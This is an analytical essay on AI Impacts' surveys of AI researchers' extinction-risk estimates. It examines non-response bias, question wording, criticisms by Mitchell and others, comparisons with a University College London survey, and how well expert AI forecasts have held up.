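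Another result from Karger's team is harder to reconcile with the 5% figure. College graduates who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", gave risk estimates nearly a million times lower than others did. Grace thinks it unlikely that the survey's respondents likewise wrote 5% when they meant something tiny. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and the many answers of 10% or more would be hard to explain this way. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

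Her argument about rounding works if people have a definite guess and report it badly, but it works less well if they only form a number when asked, because the question's format could then change the guess itself. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who otherwise defended the survey under Grace's post, thought that typical respondents had not considered AI's impacts very seriously and were reporting an intuitive sense that bad outcomes were plausible. Grace, in agreement with Dietterich, concedes in the FAQ that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and that dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

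### Which researchers count

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she generally doesn't answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected that people who get less email, who tend to be more junior, were more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome, so a skew toward junior respondents should have had little effect on the 5% estimate.

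Mitchell's other objection was that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Grace didn't answer this in Scientific American. The FAQ defends the six chosen venues by their standing in machine learning and AI, which doesn't explain why ethics conferences are missing. Adding four venues in 2023 barely changed the results, but those four also publish mainly technical work. Researchers who publish at FAccT and AIES might give extinction a lower probability, or rank discrimination and surveillance higher among the eleven scenarios.

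## October 2025 to 2026: the reply to critics and the 2024 results

Two days after presenting the 2023 results, Grace copied the post to the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called lilly objected that only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted had taken part. Those who don't worry about AI risk may have ignored the invitation, and their answers would have been different. This is unit non-response bias, and a sample of 2,778 respondents can have as much of it as a small one.

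The commenter also questioned the cost, which comes to about $139,000 at $50 per respondent. They suggested inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering each $100 to respond. If that doubled the response rate to 30%, AI Impacts would spend $120,000 on a smaller sample with less nonresponse.

Grace replied that the invitation hadn't been specific about the topic, and that when she offered $100 the year before, "if anything it lowered the response rate". She also asked why lilly's belief that many AI researchers are unconcerned should be less biased than the survey. That belief came from conversations with two computer science professors, so Grace's question was fair, but the limits of lilly's evidence don't show that the survey was representative. The commenter noted that leading medical journals, including JAMA and the BMJ, ask for response rates above 60% or 65%, and wondered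 whether the drop at $100 was statistically significant. Grace didn't answer that in the thread.

Christiano defended the survey by asking how large the response bias would have to be to undermine its results. If 40% of respondents gave a terrible outcome at least a 10% chance, and such people were three times as likely as others to respond, the true share would be about 20%. Christiano thought a factor of three was implausibly large, since the biggest differences in response rates between demographic groups were around a factor of 1.5. A factor of 1.5 would mean a true share of 30% or 50%, depending on the direction of the bias.

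Grace answered the objection about the response rate at length in the AI Impacts FAQ on 31 October 2025. Across 199 surveys analyzed by Hamilton in 2003, the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A 15% response rate is respectable by that standard, though the people who responded may still have different views from those who didn't.

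### Skipped questions and dropouts

Some critics also complained that only a handful of people had answered the extinction questions. They mistook random assignment for skipping, since only some participants were given those questions. Another complaint was that many people had dropped out of the survey, which is wrong for 2023, when 95% of the people who answered anything reached the final page.

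Grace also calculated how far missing answers could have skewed the median at worst. If 100 people start the survey and the five least concerned leave early, the original median is about 45th from the bottom of the remaining 95, near the 47.5th percentile of the answers received. If the least concerned 5% of those who stayed then skip the second extinction-related question, about 90 answers remain, and the original median is about 40th from the bottom, near the 45th percentile. Grace reports that the answers at both percentiles are still 5%.

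The published figures for the extremely bad outcome question support this. Only 42% of answers were below 5%, so the 45th percentile was at least 5%. Roughly 430 more people would have to answer, all giving less than 5%, for the median to fall below 5%. Only 74 survey participants did not answer the question.

For the second calculation, Grace pooled the three wordings of the extinction question "for simplicity". Dropouts clearly didn't produce the 5% headline figure, but the result doesn't show that each wording would pass on its own, because the pool includes the wording about loss of control, which had a median of 10%.

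### The researchers who never took part

The same method doesn't give useful bounds when it includes the people who never started the survey. Of every 100 researchers contacted, 15 took part, and about nine of those gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The true share could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the other 85 would have done so, to 94%, if all of them would have, and the true median could be almost anything.

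Christiano's approach is more informative. If s is the share of respondents who gave 5% or more, and such people were r times as likely as others to respond, the share among everyone contacted is s / (s + r(1 − s)). With s at 58%, the results are:

| How likely concerned researchers were to respond, compared with others | Share of all contacted researchers giving 5% or more |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 58% |
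| 1.4 times | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 48% |
| 2 times | 41% |
| 3 times | 32% |

A fairly small response bias would pull the median below 5%. If 17.4% of concerned researchers and 12.6% of the rest responded, the median would be on the verge of dropping below that level. But even if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, nearly a third of the field would still give 5% or more. Response bias therefore affects the exact median much more than the finding that many researchers see a real risk.

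Nobody has measured the actual ratio, so Grace relies on indirect evidence. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at questions left without answering any, which would be around 490 people. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Nearly all of them would have to be unconcerned for their absence to have changed the median.

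A vague invitation probably does matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a version of the general extinction question to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in AI Impacts' survey. The wording and answer format differed slightly, and the event took place more than two years later, but a gap that large shows how much the views of people drawn by the topic can differ from those of researchers contacted individually.

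Some researchers could still have guessed the topic, because the invitation linked to earlier surveys and the "half of AI researchers" claim had been in the New York Times by October 2023. Grace's best reply is that the 2016 survey, run when AI Impacts was "extremely non-famous", had a slightly higher response rate and the same 5% median. She also tried different logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. Response rates would also stay the same if a logo attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of skeptics.

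Demographic differences in response rates seem to have biased the results little. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. Even if no woman had given 5% or more, weighting women correctly would lower the 58% only to about 56%. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond and gave higher extinction estimates, so their underrepresentation made the results slightly less alarming. These comparisons can't detect a bias within a group, such as skeptical men declining more often than worried men.

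Grace concedes that AI safety researchers were probably keener to take part. To estimate how many could be among the respondents, she uses a question about how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, which described the subject as a particular interest. If all of them gave at least 5% and AI Impacts excluded them, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given 5% or more.

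Her strongest evidence comes from respondents at the other end of that scale, who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median answer on the extinction questions was also 5%. People who have barely considered a risk are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because they are worried about it, so committed worriers almost certainly did not produce the headline number.

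It doesn't rule out the opposite bias. A researcher who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is silly might recognize the survey and decline, and the remaining respondents' answers wouldn't reveal this. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Twelve replied, and two cited consequences they expected from this kind of research: support for slowing AI, and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

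Grace takes this to suggest that such motives could account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the figure is that high and writes that the effect would be small in any case. She is right that it would be small at 10%. If all those people would have given less than 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share giving 5% or more falls from 58% to 53%. But two out of twelve is 17%, and at that level the share falls to just under half. Twelve replies are far too few to choose between these figures.

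Grace lists non-response bias among the survey's three main limitations but finds it "implausible" that the remaining bias substantially affects the results. Her evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. It addresses the possibility that too many worried people responded well, but only lightly addresses the possibility that too few dismissive people did. She suggests paying some people much more than $50 to respond and estimating the effect, which is close to what lilly had proposed. If people who respond only for a large payment give the same answers as other respondents, non-response bias becomes much less of a concern.

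### What respondents meant by 5%

Even with a perfectly representative sample, it could be unclear what people meant by their answers. In Karger's experiment, a different format produced far lower extinction estimates, so an answer of "5%" might stand for a much smaller probability. Besides her argument about rounding, Grace points out in the AI Impacts FAQ that researchers have seen this effect only once, to her knowledge, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. She accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for small fractions of a percent, but correcting those would not change the median.

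That is reasonable, but AI Impacts could test it. It already randomly assigns people to different ways of giving dates, and it could do the same with percentages and "1 in X" answers. The examples of rare events would need a separate test, since mentioning a 1-in-300,000 chance may itself lower people's estimates.

Grace's more important concession is that the extinction questions also count permanent disempowerment. She sees some evidence that respondents put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other catastrophes, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about problems other than extinction. She adds that "extinction" and "permanent disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. A reader who hears "extinction" may picture a weapon or a plague, while the respondent was thinking of people gradually losing control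 of their institutions.

She nevertheless introduces her list by saying that the limitations don't affect the results about "extinction or similar". For this limitation, that is true only if the claim includes "or similar". Asking respondents to divide their probability between extinction and disempowerment would largely resolve the problem.

### A larger survey and a 3% figure

Grace defends her methods by comparing them with those of a University College London team that surveyed AI researchers in summer 2024 and published *Visions, values, voices* in March 2025. That survey had 53% more respondents than AI Impacts' 2023 round but a response rate of only 4%. Grace also criticizes the team for not being transparent about how it chose whom to invite, apparently excluding 20% of completed surveys, and not reporting any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. AI Impacts' survey looks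 clearly better on these points, although a response rate can be higher than 4% and still be low.

The London results and Grace's can both be right. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked for the "one thing" that most worried them about AI. That figure measures which worry comes first to mind, while Grace's 5% is a median estimate of the probability of extinction. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* notes that a larger group than the 3% mentioned the control or alignment of future AI.

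The two surveys agree on everyday risks. Tech Brew (2025) reported that misinformation and fake news topped the London list of concerns, at 77%, just as deepfakes and other false information topped AI Impacts' list. Researchers in both surveys were also more hopeful than not. In the London survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9% saw more risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that surveys asking for dates and probabilities "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in science. This is a fair criticism of headlines based on a single median, but less fair to Grace, who has repeatedly published charts of the individual answers and stressed how much they differ.

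### The 2024 round

Grace wrote the FAQ partly to prepare readers for the 2024 survey. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer evidence in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. Three months later, the FAQ still described them as "coming soon". Grace also used the FAQ to defend releasing the 2023 results before a journal had accepted them, arguing that AI survey results are "much more interesting sooner than later". The long wait for the 2024 results fits poorly with that argument.

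AI Impacts published the 2024 results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", matches Grace's reading of the 2023 results, which was that researchers disagreed widely, were seriously concerned about risk, and gave earlier dates for advanced AI.

AI Impacts' 2024 survey was smaller than its 2023 round, although AI Impacts described it as the largest at the time. It was also smaller than the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which reached more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues describe theirs as the largest to date, and these numbers better support their claim.

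The response rate also seems to have fallen. Grace describes the twelve people who explained why they declined as a handful "out of tens of thousands". If AI Impacts contacted at least 20,000 researchers, under 8% took part, about half the 2023 rate. A lower rate doesn't prove that the 2024 sample is more biased, but the low dropout rate and demographic comparisons in the FAQ describe the 2023 sample, and AI Impacts can't assume they also hold for 2024.

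### How the forecasts have fared

The first limitation Grace lists is that the forecasts are unreliable. She argues that because respondents disagree so much, their individual forecasts must be fairly inaccurate on average, although their combined judgment could still be good. AI's recent progress supports her caution and suggests in which direction the forecasts tend to err.

Other surveys of experts show the same disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey, separate from those by AI Impacts, about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

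In the 2022 tournament that produced the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%, Karger's team also asked experts and superforecasters when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both groups thought it unlikely by 2025, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced results at gold-medal level in July of that year. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, the superforecasters by more.

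Experts in the 2022 tournament expected progress on benchmarks to come later than it did, which is the opposite of the error people commonly worry about in surveys like Grace's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which should make the forecast dates too early. The experts' errors on short-range forecasts don't prove that AI Impacts' date of 2047 for HLMI is too late, but they make it harder to treat that date as hype.

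The tournament also helps Grace somewhat in judging whose guesses to trust. The experts forecast AI benchmark results better than the superforecasters, whose record might otherwise be a reason to prefer their far lower estimate of extinction risk from AI. If that estimate depended on expecting slow progress, it is now less reassuring, but forecasting benchmark scores well doesn't make anyone right about the chance of a catastrophe.
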